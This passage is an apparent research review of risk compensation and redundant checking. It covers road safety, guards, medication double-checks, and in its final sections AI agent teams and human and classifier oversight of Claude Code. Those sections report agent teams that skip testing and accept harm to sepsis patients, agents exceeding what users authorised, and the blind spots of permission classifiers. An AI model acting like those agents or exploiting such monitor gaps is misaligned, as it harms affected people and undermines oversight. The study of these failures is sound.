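Supporters of a fixed risk target often cite Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Deaths and injuries fell sharply at once, then returned to their earlier levels over about a year. This is good evidence that people drive more carefully when a road feels dangerous, but weak evidence for a fixed target. The switch didn't make Swedish roads permanently safer, so almost any theory would predict a return to the old accident rate once drivers were used to the new side.

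The long decline in road deaths is much harder for Wilde to explain. Kahane reports that 28,183 occupants of cars and light trucks died in the United States in 1960, over 662 billion vehicle miles. In 2012, 21,696 died over 2,653 billion miles, an 81% lower death rate per mile. Better equipment was only one of several causes, but his theory predicts no lasting decline of this kind unless people become less willing to accept risk.

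Faster travel cannot reconcile Wilde's theory with the fall in deaths per mile. The theory concerns risk per hour on the road, as the ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) states it, so it allows risk per mile to fall if people travel faster. But for the death rate per hour to have stayed constant between 1960 and 2012, average speed would have had to rise more than fivefold, for example from 30 miles per hour to about 156.

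Wilde could still say that Americans' target level of risk had fallen. Masliah (2018), in *Risk Compensation*, objects that any lasting fall in accidents would then count as proof that the target had changed. Vrolix adds that the theory doesn't explain how people set their target or how a researcher could measure it. Letting the target change therefore protects the theory from evidence that seems to refute its testable version, but leaves it unable to predict how people will respond to a new safeguard.

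### Seat belts and people outside the car

A seat belt protects the person wearing it but does not directly protect pedestrians. If belted drivers become more reckless, deaths among people outside the car should rise. Researchers can therefore look for risk compensation in those deaths without separating it from the belt's own benefit.

Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), applied this test to all 50 US states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. States introduced their laws at different times, starting with New York in December 1984, so they could compare states that had just acted with states that had not. They also had data on belt use. Laws that let police stop a driver solely for not wearing a belt raised usage by about 22 percentage points, compared with about 11 for laws that let police issue a fine only after stopping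 the driver for something else.

People are more likely to buckle up when driving is dangerous, which can make belts look as if they cause deaths. Cohen and Einav dealt with this by using only the changes in belt use that seat belt laws produced. They estimated that each extra percentage point of use saved 136 lives a year, and found no statistically significant effect on deaths outside the car. They could reproduce some earlier findings of compensation, but only when they left out this correction.

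They calculated that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, fewer than the federal government's estimate of 5,536. This gap might seem to support Peltzman. If changed driving explained all of it, the offset would be between 46% and 73%, but deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should also have risen. The government may instead have overestimated how effective belts are, or the people who started wearing them because of the law may have differed from those who already did.

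Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019. The stricter laws were associated with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among occupants, and the main results again showed no effect on people outside the car. Some alternative versions showed an increase. For example, when the researchers gave more weight to populous states, moving from the weaker law to the stricter one was associated with more deaths outside the car in three of four versions.

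Some earlier studies also found harm to others. Vrolix reports that Evans and Graham, using data from 1975 to 1987, found about 8% fewer deaths among occupants after seat-belt laws, but in states with the weaker kind of law, deaths rose by 8.7% among pedestrians and 14.3% among cyclists. Even these increases would offset only a modest share of the lives saved. Cohen and Einav put annual deaths at roughly 35,000 inside cars and 5,000 outside. An 8% fall in deaths inside cars would save 2,800 people. If all deaths outside cars rose by the 14.3% found for cyclists, 715 more people would die, cancelling about a quarter of the gain.

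Small experiments suggest that drivers who aren't used to seat belts compensate when they wear them. In Streff and Geller's go-kart experiment, people who drove without a belt and then put one on sped up. In Janssen's study of drivers on a 105-kilometer freeway route in the Netherlands, people who didn't normally wear belts drove faster when required to wear them. Both results are compatible with a small effect across a whole population, since most belted drivers have worn belts for years and no longer notice them.

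### Brakes and airbags

Anti-lock brakes stop the wheels from locking, so a driver can steer while braking hard. They did well on test tracks, and German researchers used them to test Wilde's theory before they became common. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures* (1994), Aschenbrenner and Biehl randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes. Random assignment matters because cautious drivers would otherwise tend to choose the safer cars.

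The cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Their drivers went faster, took corners more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and created more situations in which somebody had to act quickly to avoid a collision. In a further year of records from the same company, the accident rates again didn't differ, but the cabs with better brakes had more accidents on slippery roads, where the brakes should have helped most. Few if any road studies come closer to showing a safety benefit fully offset by riskier driving, and the researchers observed the change in driving as well as the lack of a benefit.

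Drivers may not all respond to anti-lock brakes in the same way. In Oslo, Sagberg and colleagues filmed taxis on the way to the airport and found that those with anti-lock brakes followed the car ahead by 2.2 seconds, while the others left 2.8. But in a study for NHTSA, drivers used a car with anti-lock brakes for one month and a car without them for another, and the brakes had no significant effect on their speed, following distance, lane changes or any other measure of driving. Taxi drivers earn money by finishing trips sooner, which may explain the difference. A month may also be too short for ordinary drivers to discover what the brakes can do.

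Using crash records, Evans and Gerrish found that on wet roads, anti-lock brakes cut the risk of running into the car ahead by 32% and raised the risk of being hit from behind by 30%. A car that stops quickly is more likely to be hit by a car behind it that can't, so the increase could have occurred without any reckless driving. Establishing risk compensation therefore requires evidence that behavior changed, as well as evidence that a safeguard's benefit disappeared.

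This is the main weakness of the best-known study of airbags. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, used records on 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996. In that period, 271 of them switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes. The researchers accounted for safety-conscious drivers being more likely to buy both. They found no significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries, and inferred that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

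The study had no data on how fast anyone drove, however, and its sample contained few serious accidents. Before weighting, there were 614 accidents with only property damage, 16 with a possible injury and 16 with an evident injury or worse. Engineers had estimated that airbags would reduce the chance of injury by 20%. Even if every driver in the sample had gained an airbag, that would have removed only about three of the 16 worst accidents, a change that is very hard to distinguish from chance. The results are therefore consistent both with drivers fully offsetting the benefit of airbags and with airbags working as designed.

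### Racing, helmets and HIV prevention

Stock-car racing offers some of the strongest evidence of large compensation. Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and Pope and Tollison (2010) studied NASCAR, the main American series, and both found that drivers raced more recklessly when they were better protected. Racing suits this research because each race has a detailed record and drivers compete on the same track for the same prize. It is also an extreme case, since a little more speed can win a race.

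There is little evidence that bicycle helmets lead to riskier cycling. In a 2019 systematic review of 23 studies by Esmaeilikia and colleagues, 18 studies did not support the idea, three had mixed results and two supported it. In a Norwegian experiment, Sundfør, Fyhri and colleagues had cyclists ride a test route with and without a helmet, then repeat it after a couple of hours of getting used to wearing one. The cyclists did not ride faster once they were used to the helmet.

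Comparisons between people who choose to wear helmets and people who don't are less useful, because careful people may be more likely to wear them. *Unhelmeted Riding, Drunk Riding, and Unlicensed Riding among Motorcyclists*, a study from Taiwan, reports that riders without helmets were more likely to be drunk or unlicensed, and treats this as evidence against compensation. But a careful rider could go a little faster because of the helmet and still be safer than a reckless rider without one.

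A laboratory result points the other way. In *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking*, Gamble and Walker (2016) told participants that they were wearing an eye tracker, which was mounted on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap. Those with the helmet took more risks in the laboratory tasks, even though it couldn't protect them from anything in those tasks. If the effect is real, a visible safety device can make people bolder about dangers it does nothing to reduce, which is closer to false confidence than to a rational response to added protection.

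Doctors worried about risk compensation when they began to offer pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, a drug taken to avoid catching HIV. McCormack and colleagues (2016) tested it in the PROUD trial, which randomly assigned 544 men who have sex with men at English clinics to start the drug immediately or a year later. The men knew which group they were in, so those on the drug could have taken more risks in response. Three men in the immediate group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the deferred group, an 86% lower rate of infection. Other sexually transmitted infections were about as common in both groups, although some men on PrEP seemed to take more risks.

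The 86% already includes the effect of any change in behavior, so any offset for HIV was far from complete. Other infections are a more sensitive test because PrEP doesn't prevent them, so extra risk-taking would show up as an increase. *Give PrEP a chance* (2019) goes too far in arguing that this field should abandon the idea of risk compensation, partly on the grounds that later work has shown Peltzman's original result to be wrong. The idea doesn't depend on Peltzman's numbers, and the Munich taxi drivers are better evidence for it.

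### Why the offset is usually partial

A driver who gets a safer car can drive faster at the old level of risk, keep the old speed and be safer, or do some of each. Most people want both speed and safety, so they usually take some of each. As the economic models showed, the offset reaches 100% only under particular conditions.

Safeguards also reduce only some of the harms of an accident. Vrolix cites estimates that a seat belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death in a crash by 40% to 50%. To face the same danger of death as before, a belted driver would have to crash 67% to 100% more often, assuming the crashes were equally severe. Those extra crashes would still wreck the car, raise the insurance premium and perhaps lead to the loss of a license. The driver therefore has good reasons to take much less extra risk than would cancel the belt's benefit.

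In a 2000 lecture to injury-prevention researchers, James Hedlund proposed four conditions that help explain why some safeguards lead to more compensation than others. People are unlikely to compensate if they don't notice the safeguard, if it doesn't affect them physically or mentally, if they have no motive to change what they do, or if someone tightly controls their behavior.

Taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes met all four conditions. They felt the brakes working, the car handled differently, faster trips paid better and nobody controlled how they drove. NASCAR drivers have an even stronger motive to drive faster. An airbag is hidden until a crash and gives the driver no feedback on an ordinary trip. Cyclists notice their helmets, but they may have little to gain from riding more dangerously, and their legs limit how fast they can go. Vrolix describes several studies that fit the same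 pattern, in which people compensated more for measures that prevent crashes than for measures that reduce injuries.

The conditions are more useful for identifying where compensation is unlikely than for predicting its size. Men on PrEP noticed the drug, had a clear motive to change and were free to do so, yet on average their behaviour changed little. Rune Elvik, a Norwegian road-safety researcher, argued that people are more likely to compensate for a measure if they had already adapted to the danger it removes. For example, drivers who slow down on a narrow road will speed up when engineers widen it, while drivers who never slowed down have no caution to give up. This matches the models' prediction that a developer compensates most when danger has been holding it back.

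Over-reliance is a separate problem that these conditions don't capture well. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the one ahead. In a simulator study that Vrolix describes, Stanton and colleagues made the system fail, and four of the 12 drivers hit the car in front. They had driven no faster and followed no more closely than when driving manually, so they hadn't chosen a riskier way of driving, but they had stopped being ready to take over.

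### Applying the conditions to AI

Hedlund wrote about injuries. The following application of his conditions to AI is an inference about whether compensation is likely, not how large it would be.

| Condition | AI developer | AI user |
|---|---|---|
| Notices the safeguard | Yes. It builds and tests the safeguard | Sometimes. A user sees a refusal or a request for approval, but may never see a classifier or a monitor |
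| Is affected by it | Yes, if the safeguard removes a reason for holding back a model | Yes, if the system makes fewer mistakes or seems safe to leave alone. A filter for questions about pathogens makes no difference to an accountant |
| Has a motive to change | Usually strong, since a wider or earlier release can bring revenue and an advantage over rivals | Often strong, since checking the system's work takes time |
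| Is free to change | Largely, unless law or a binding policy restricts the release | Depends on the product and the employer, which may require review or limit what the system can do |

A developer deciding whether to release a model is therefore more like a racing driver than a cyclist with a helmet. Users' situations vary more. Someone supervising a coding agent can see that it runs in a restricted environment and may save hours by approving its actions without reading them. The same person may not know about a classifier that screens for chemical weapons, and would then have no reason to behave differently if the developer removed it.

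A driver who speeds because of a seat belt risks being hurt in a crash, and fear of injury helps to keep the offset partial on the roads. Managers at an AI developer have less to fear for themselves, because most of the harm from a dangerous model can fall on people outside the company that released it. The offset could therefore be larger for AI developers, even if their managers are no more reckless than the average driver.

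Deaths among pedestrians and cyclists are the nearest road equivalent to harm that a developer causes to others. Cohen and Einav found no significant increase in these deaths, but Evans and Graham did. A driver's wish to avoid a crash also protects pedestrians, because many crashes that would kill a pedestrian would also damage the car or put the driver in court. An AI developer's self-interest gives the public similar protection only where an accident would also harm the company.

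A developer also learns more slowly than a taxi driver, who brakes hundreds of times a day and soon finds out how much better the new brakes are. A developer can test its safeguards and count the ordinary attacks they stop, but it has little experience of the rare attack that would cause a catastrophe. It may therefore adjust its behavior to a safeguard's apparent strength for years before learning that the safeguard is weaker than it seemed.

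Road studies also average over thousands of people. An offset of 25% might mean that everyone compensates a little, or that a quarter of drivers compensate fully and the rest not at all. The total number of road deaths is the same either way. Only a few companies release the most capable AI models, and each release can reach millions of users, so the response of a single company may matter more than the average.

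## Experiments and field studies on adding more checkers

People who look for errors may relax if somebody else is looking too, whereas a seat belt works equally well whether or not the car has an airbag.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at US nuclear facilities. Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure. He described three ways redundancy, the use of backups, can backfire.

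### Engines, guards and aspirin bottles

One danger is a common-mode error, a single fault that disables every component. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's example of a jumbo jet. An extra engine can keep the plane in the air if the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures would destroy the other engines. If each engine also has a 10% chance of failing, far more than in reality, a plane with one engine has a 10% chance of losing all power. With two engines the chance falls to 8.2%, but with three it rises to 11.5%, because the added danger of fire outweighs the benefit of another backup. Boeing used a similar analysis when it gave the 777 two engines.

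Each additional guard raises the chance of hiring someone who helps the attackers, just as each additional engine raises the chance of an engine fire.

A backup can also endanger the system it backs up in unexpected ways. Arms Control Wonk's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2009) retells a case from an earlier book by Sagan. The US Air Force kept a B-52 bomber circling over its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the radar stopped reporting, the crew could say whether an attack had destroyed it or only the line had failed. The bomber crashed about seven miles from the base. If it had hit the radar, the United States might have concluded that a Soviet attack had begun.

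Sagan's second concern was social shirking, which can affect guards because they know about each other, but not engines. The design writer Don Norman suspected something similar in the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), he wrote that more than 100 people had reviewed the craft without noticing that some switches were apparently upside down. Norman's explanation is a guess, since nobody knows whether ten reviewers would have found the mistake.

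Sagan calls risk compensation "overcompensation." He cited research that found more children were poisoned after laws required child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles, because parents left the bottles outside the medicine cabinet. He also used overcompensation to explain the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

### How much shirking cancels out a second checker

Suppose that one checker catches 90% of errors and misses 10%. A second checker joins, and both relax until each catches only 65%. If their misses are independent, the two together miss

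0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225, or 12.25%

so they do worse than one careful person. They break even when each catches about 68%, because 0.316 × 0.316 is 0.10. Three checkers break even at about 54% each.

The better the original checker, the less two replacements can relax without missing more errors overall. To match a checker who catches 99% of errors, two people must each catch 90%, but to match one who catches 50%, they need to catch only 29% each. Shared blind spots also raise the catch rate each person needs. If 5% of errors are too well hidden for anyone to find, two people replacing a checker who catches 90% must each catch about 73% of all errors.

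In an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, participants heard what seemed to be another person having a seizure. According to tianpan.co's *The AI Bystander Effect* (2026), 85% helped when they thought they were alone with the victim, compared with 31% when they believed four others could hear. If five people each had an independent 31% chance of helping, at least one would help 84% of the time, so the drop in each person's readiness to help would almost exactly cancel the benefit of four more witnesses.

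Sagan's illustration of shirking assumed a much steeper decline. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) explains that Sagan started with one guard who was 75% effective and subtracted 15 percentage points from every guard's effectiveness each time another joined, so that with six guards, each one's effectiveness is zero. Bunn thought it more plausible that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a percentage of its current level. The table compares the guards' combined effectiveness under these assumptions.

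| Guards | Each newcomer takes off 15 points | Each newcomer takes off 15% | Each newcomer takes off 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, the best number of guards is two. With a 15% loss, it is about five, and a few more do little harm. With a 5% loss, six guards are already about 99% effective, and more add almost nothing. No public data showed which curve was right, but Bunn pointed out that many facilities employ large guard forces, which suggests that their managers have not seen effectiveness collapse after a handful of guards.

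Bunn also gave reasons why more guards could improve security. Guards at some US nuclear plants said they would probably run if terrorists attacked, because they were hopelessly outgunned. A larger force might stand and fight. It could also assign two people to every critical task, so that no traitor could act alone. But a facility that expands in a hurry may overwork its guards or hire unsuitable ones. Bunn wanted facilities to use data from mock attacks to determine whether adding guards helps, but recognized that guards are less likely to shirk when they know they are being tested.

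In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) built Sagan's three mechanisms into a computer simulation in which managers hire guards whenever security seems too low. Common-mode error, in the form of infiltrators, made security fall as the force grew. Shirking alone wasted money but did not stop managers from reaching their security target. It did more damage when combined with infiltration, because managers had to hire more guards to do the same work and so let in more infiltrators. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security, but it led managers to open risky facilities until they had no margin of safety left. Ghaffarzadegan counted the results as support for Sagan on common-mode error and shirking, but only common-mode error reduced security on its own.

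The finding on shirking depends on the assumption that guards never fall below 55% of full effectiveness. In the conference version of the model, Ghaffarzadegan assumed that 10 guards do the work of 10, 12 do the work of 8.4, and 20 do the work of 11. A manager who stopped at 12 would therefore make the facility less secure than with 10. The simulated managers keep adding guards until about 17 do the work of 10.

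Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, argued that Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. George Apostolakis, another critic, doubted that additional guards are backups at all, because one guard can't necessarily do the whole job. This matters for AI safeguards because many of them do different jobs. A company's identity checks and output classifiers check different things, while two employees who review the same flagged conversation check the same thing.

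### Experiments with two human checkers

Psychologists have tested for shirking, which they call social loafing, by giving people the same task alone and in pairs. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) summarizes this work. Domeinski and colleagues, and Cymek in an earlier study, had people supervise an automated chemical plant and recorded how often they verified its decisions. People in pairs each verified fewer decisions than people working alone. In one of these studies, the two members of a pair together did not verify significantly more decisions than one person working alone.

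In two aviation studies, including one by Skitka and colleagues, crews of two detected no more autopilot failures than individuals did. The researchers suspected loafing but had not measured effort. Automation bias could produce the same result, because two people who both trust the autopilot will tend to overlook the same failures.

Checkers who work one after the other do better, at least when they can't see each other's answers. In Cymek's first experiment, 60 participants searched 320 blurred images, designed to resemble mammograms, for a rare letter E. They could sharpen only a small area at a time, which let Cymek record where they looked and for how long. Twenty worked alone. The other 40 believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair, and that neither inspector could see the other's marks. None of them actually had a partner, and Cymek combined their results afterwards.

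People who thought they had a partner showed no sign of loafing. They searched for as long, and covered as much of each image, as people working alone. A single inspector found 39.8% of the targets and a pair found 70.9%, slightly more than the roughly 64% expected from two independent people of the same ability. Pairs also raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 per pair compared with 1.6 per person.

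In the second experiment, the second inspectors could see the first inspectors' marks. They spent significantly less time searching but found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs still did better than people working alone.

Second checkers seem to slacken more when the first checker is more reliable. In a study of document checking, people spent less time and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had checked first, but not when the first person was less reliable. Cymek and Dietrich Manzey found the same problem in chemical quality control, where people who received the ratings of a nearly flawless partner checked much less often and missed defects. In a study of materials testing, telling second inspectors that their colleague was very experienced made no difference, perhaps because they could see that the colleague had found only 66% of the flaws. People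 may work harder than usual to make up for a weak partner, or to outdo a partner when others can see who did what.

A person who reviews content after an AI classifier has screened it sees the classifier's verdict, and a better classifier seems to give the reviewer less reason to look closely. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested a similar arrangement with 42 students who searched images of 320 circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, while others received boards that an industrial robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, then omitted five defects.

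People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, and people working after the robot found 3.3, a small to medium effect (r = 0.29). Both groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered about the same area. People in the robot group seem to have kept looking without paying full attention, which would not show up in a log of their working hours. The evidence is thin because it comes from five defects, and the difference would narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance in a two-sided test.

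This lapse roughly doubled the misses of each human–robot pair but removed only a small part of the benefit of having two inspectors. Assuming people left the robot's correct marks alone, each pair missed about 1.7 of the 96 defects. It would have missed about 0.8 with full attention, while a person working alone missed about 19.

### Double-checking medication

Hospitals have tried the same remedy for decades by asking two nurses to verify a drug before one gives it to a patient. Koyama and colleagues (2020) systematically reviewed the research and, as *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports, found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies comparing the two had not established how often nurses actually checked independently.

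*Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* goes further and cites the review as finding that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, is not effective. The evidence doesn't justify that conclusion. If researchers don't know whether the second check took place, they can learn little from a disappointing error rate about what a proper check would achieve.

Some results are more favorable. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. This 29% reduction amounts to one error prevented for roughly every 1,160 medications, and the researchers doubted that it mattered clinically. In a study of missed antibiotic doses in intensive care units, double-checking was associated with a 30% lower risk of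 omission.

*Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 Italian neonatal units. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors compared with units that double-checked every drug. However, units with no double check did not report significantly more errors than units that double-checked every drug. These comparisons are hard to interpret because units may differ in how many errors they notice and admit to, or may have introduced checks because they already had a problem.

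Many double checks are incomplete or not independent. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* describes "primed" checks, in which the second nurse hears or sees the answer before confirming it. It lists interruptions, heavy workloads and having no colleague available among the reasons nurses don't follow the procedure. In a hospital simulation reported in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff performed a median of one of the seven items in a double check. Slightly under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% completed any other item.

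Some of these failures are social shirking in Sagan's sense, as when a nurse signs without looking because a trusted colleague has already signed. More staff could make that worse. Other failures happen because a nurse can't find a colleague, and more staff would help with those. Field studies that record only the number of errors can't show which cause was responsible.

### Teams of AI agents

Teams of AI agents, which are increasingly common, can also let safety problems pass. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested teams on 12 tasks and found that they behaved less ethically than a single agent running on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) investigated why, using five of Anthropic's Claude models.

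For one task, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of those cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, and with $500 for everyone else, the average came to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up for lower costs. For another task, they built a news recommender for which avoiding misinformation conflicted with attracting views.

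In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coders, who could not message one another. Teams generally chose less safety than single agents, but the gap varied greatly. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team built it. On the recommender, the same model had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points.

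Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility. They had another model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, whether any had noticed that it was harming people, and whether any had tried to fix it. Teams tested less, noticed less and were less likely to act on what they noticed. Across all five models, the gap on the sepsis task was 24.1 points. Adjusting statistically for these three behaviors reduced the gap to 3.9 points, so the behaviors accounted for 84% of it. On the recommender, they accounted for only 16% of a 12.4-point gap, and that share was not statistically significant.

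The 84% is an association, because the researchers randomly assigned how agents were organized but not whether they tested or fixed anything. The model that read the transcripts also had information about how each run turned out. It had to support every judgment with a quotation, but the information that a program had missed most of its sepsis cases could still have influenced which evidence it selected.

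The researchers then tried different arrangements to make the teams safer. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement added to the safety score, compared with an ordinary team.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 (not significant) |
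| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead and a specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any file. The manager wrote the specification before dividing up the work. Combining the safety lead with the specification was the most reliable remedy, although on the recommender it closed only about two thirds of the gap. The specification seems to have worked by making agents more cautious in their own parts of the program, since it did not lead them to test the whole program more often.

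Adding reviewers did not reliably help. The researchers tried giving each coder a dedicated reviewer, having coders review each other, and having the manager review everything, each with and without instructions to look for safety problems in the system as a whole. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety, or requiring coders to report concerns to the manager, did not reliably help either.

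A different kind of task gave similar results for one older model. Teams using Claude Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals for ten clients, some of whom had harmless requests while others wanted help with things like evading sanctions. The teams' proposals scored lower on ethics than a single agent's. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' scores above the single agent's, and adding a safety specification raised them further. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller for most of the newer models.

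### Whether people and AI agents shirk for the same reasons

Srinivasan and colleagues define diffusion of responsibility by behavior, as agents failing in a team to prevent a harm they would prevent alone. By that definition, the agents resemble the witnesses to the seizure, though the causes may be different.

People loaf partly because effort is unpleasant and nobody will know who slacked off. *Collaborating with Virtual Assistants in Organizations* describes an experiment by Alnuaimi and colleagues with 140 people in 32 teams, in which diffusion of responsibility, blame-shifting and a dehumanized view of teammates partly explained why people in larger and more dispersed teams loafed more. Nobody has shown that AI agents have such motives. A simpler explanation is that a coder who is given one eighth of a project does only that part. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely,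 and an agent that rewrites its colleagues' work without permission can be dangerous too.

The experiments also differ in design. In the first image-search experiment, Cymek gave all participants the same images and varied little except what they believed about a partner. The AI study simultaneously changed the size of each agent's job, the information it received and the presence of teammates. A human programmer asked to write one module might also leave the finished product untested without shirking.

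Even when the researchers told every coder to test the whole system and fix any safety problem, wherever it came from, teams did not reliably match a single agent. Narrow instructions alone do not easily explain this. Giving a similar duty to one named coder worked much better on the sepsis task. This fits the idea that each of the eight agents left the job to the others, but timing might also explain it, since a coder who finishes early has no complete program to test. A cleaner experiment would give one agent the whole job, tell it in half of the runs that another agent will check the result, and measure whether it then tests its own work less.

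## Experiments and usage data on people supervising AI agents

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer. Some commands can delete work or send secrets to strangers, so the agent usually has to ask before it acts. The programmer then checks a machine's work, as Cymek's inspectors checked their robot's, but the requests arrive all day and most are harmless.

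### From permission prompts to auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode in which it shows the user most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network, and waits for permission before taking them. Users who tire of this can tell it to stop asking about certain commands, or bypass the prompts altogether. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced a mode that leaves most of these decisions to a classifier, available as a preview for customers on the Team plan.

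Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. File reads and edits inside the project folder go ahead without review, and the classifier judges nearly everything else. It makes a quick first decision, and if that decision is to block, it reasons about the action before deciding again. It sees the user's request and the agent's proposed action, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve. If a user asks for old branches (parallel versions of the code) to be cleaned up and the agent tries to delete some from a shared server, the classifier should block the deletion because it is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking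 the user.

Auto mode became available to all Claude Code users on July 10. On August 14, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several plans, including Pro, Max and Team. Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation now lists it as the starting mode on every plan for recent versions used in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

Anthropic first meant auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise have bypassed the approval prompts, and warned that it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. As the default, it also reaches people who had been approving actions by hand, for whom it is an improvement only if they weren't checking very well.

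### What people do with the prompts

Anthropic first reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August. These rates don't prove that people had stopped reading the prompts. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97% of them, and the refusal rate may have fallen because the agent made fewer bad requests. Users rejected 39% of Claude's proposed plans, which suggests that they review some requests more carefully than others, but people can also reject a plan they consider safe because they dislike the approach.

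Users' settings are better evidence that many want to avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts bypassed.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a small study of permission systems, first asked its 16 participants about their habits. Only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used the "Always Allow" button just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

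More attention from users would not always help. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval prompts. In 31, the prompt told the user too little to judge the action. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it also approves whatever code the script contains.

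### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic tested how well people review permission prompts by hiring 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers worked in a coding environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the organizers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

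The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, so the number of commands both blocked can be calculated.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 |

If a tester had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the two together would have stopped only six more commands. Two independent checkers with the same success rates would have stopped about 16 more, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. The testers had no reason to think anything else was checking the commands. If they had known about the classifier, social shirking might have made them even less careful.

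Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention after answering too many prompts, may have contributed to this decline. But fatigue can't be the main problem, because testers missed about 83% of the commands even at the start. The decline may also reflect differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who approve without reading may get through 50 prompts sooner.

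The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at stake. But people who know they are being evaluated may try harder than usual, and it is hard to say which effect was larger.

Clearly dangerous commands are also relatively easy for a classifier to catch. But in Anthropic's test on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, an earlier version of its classifier missed 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that automated checkers in three coding agents approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions when the user's request didn't state the limits, and far fewer when it did. Human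 review may be most valuable when it's unclear what the user has authorized, because users know what they meant.

### Experience and oversight

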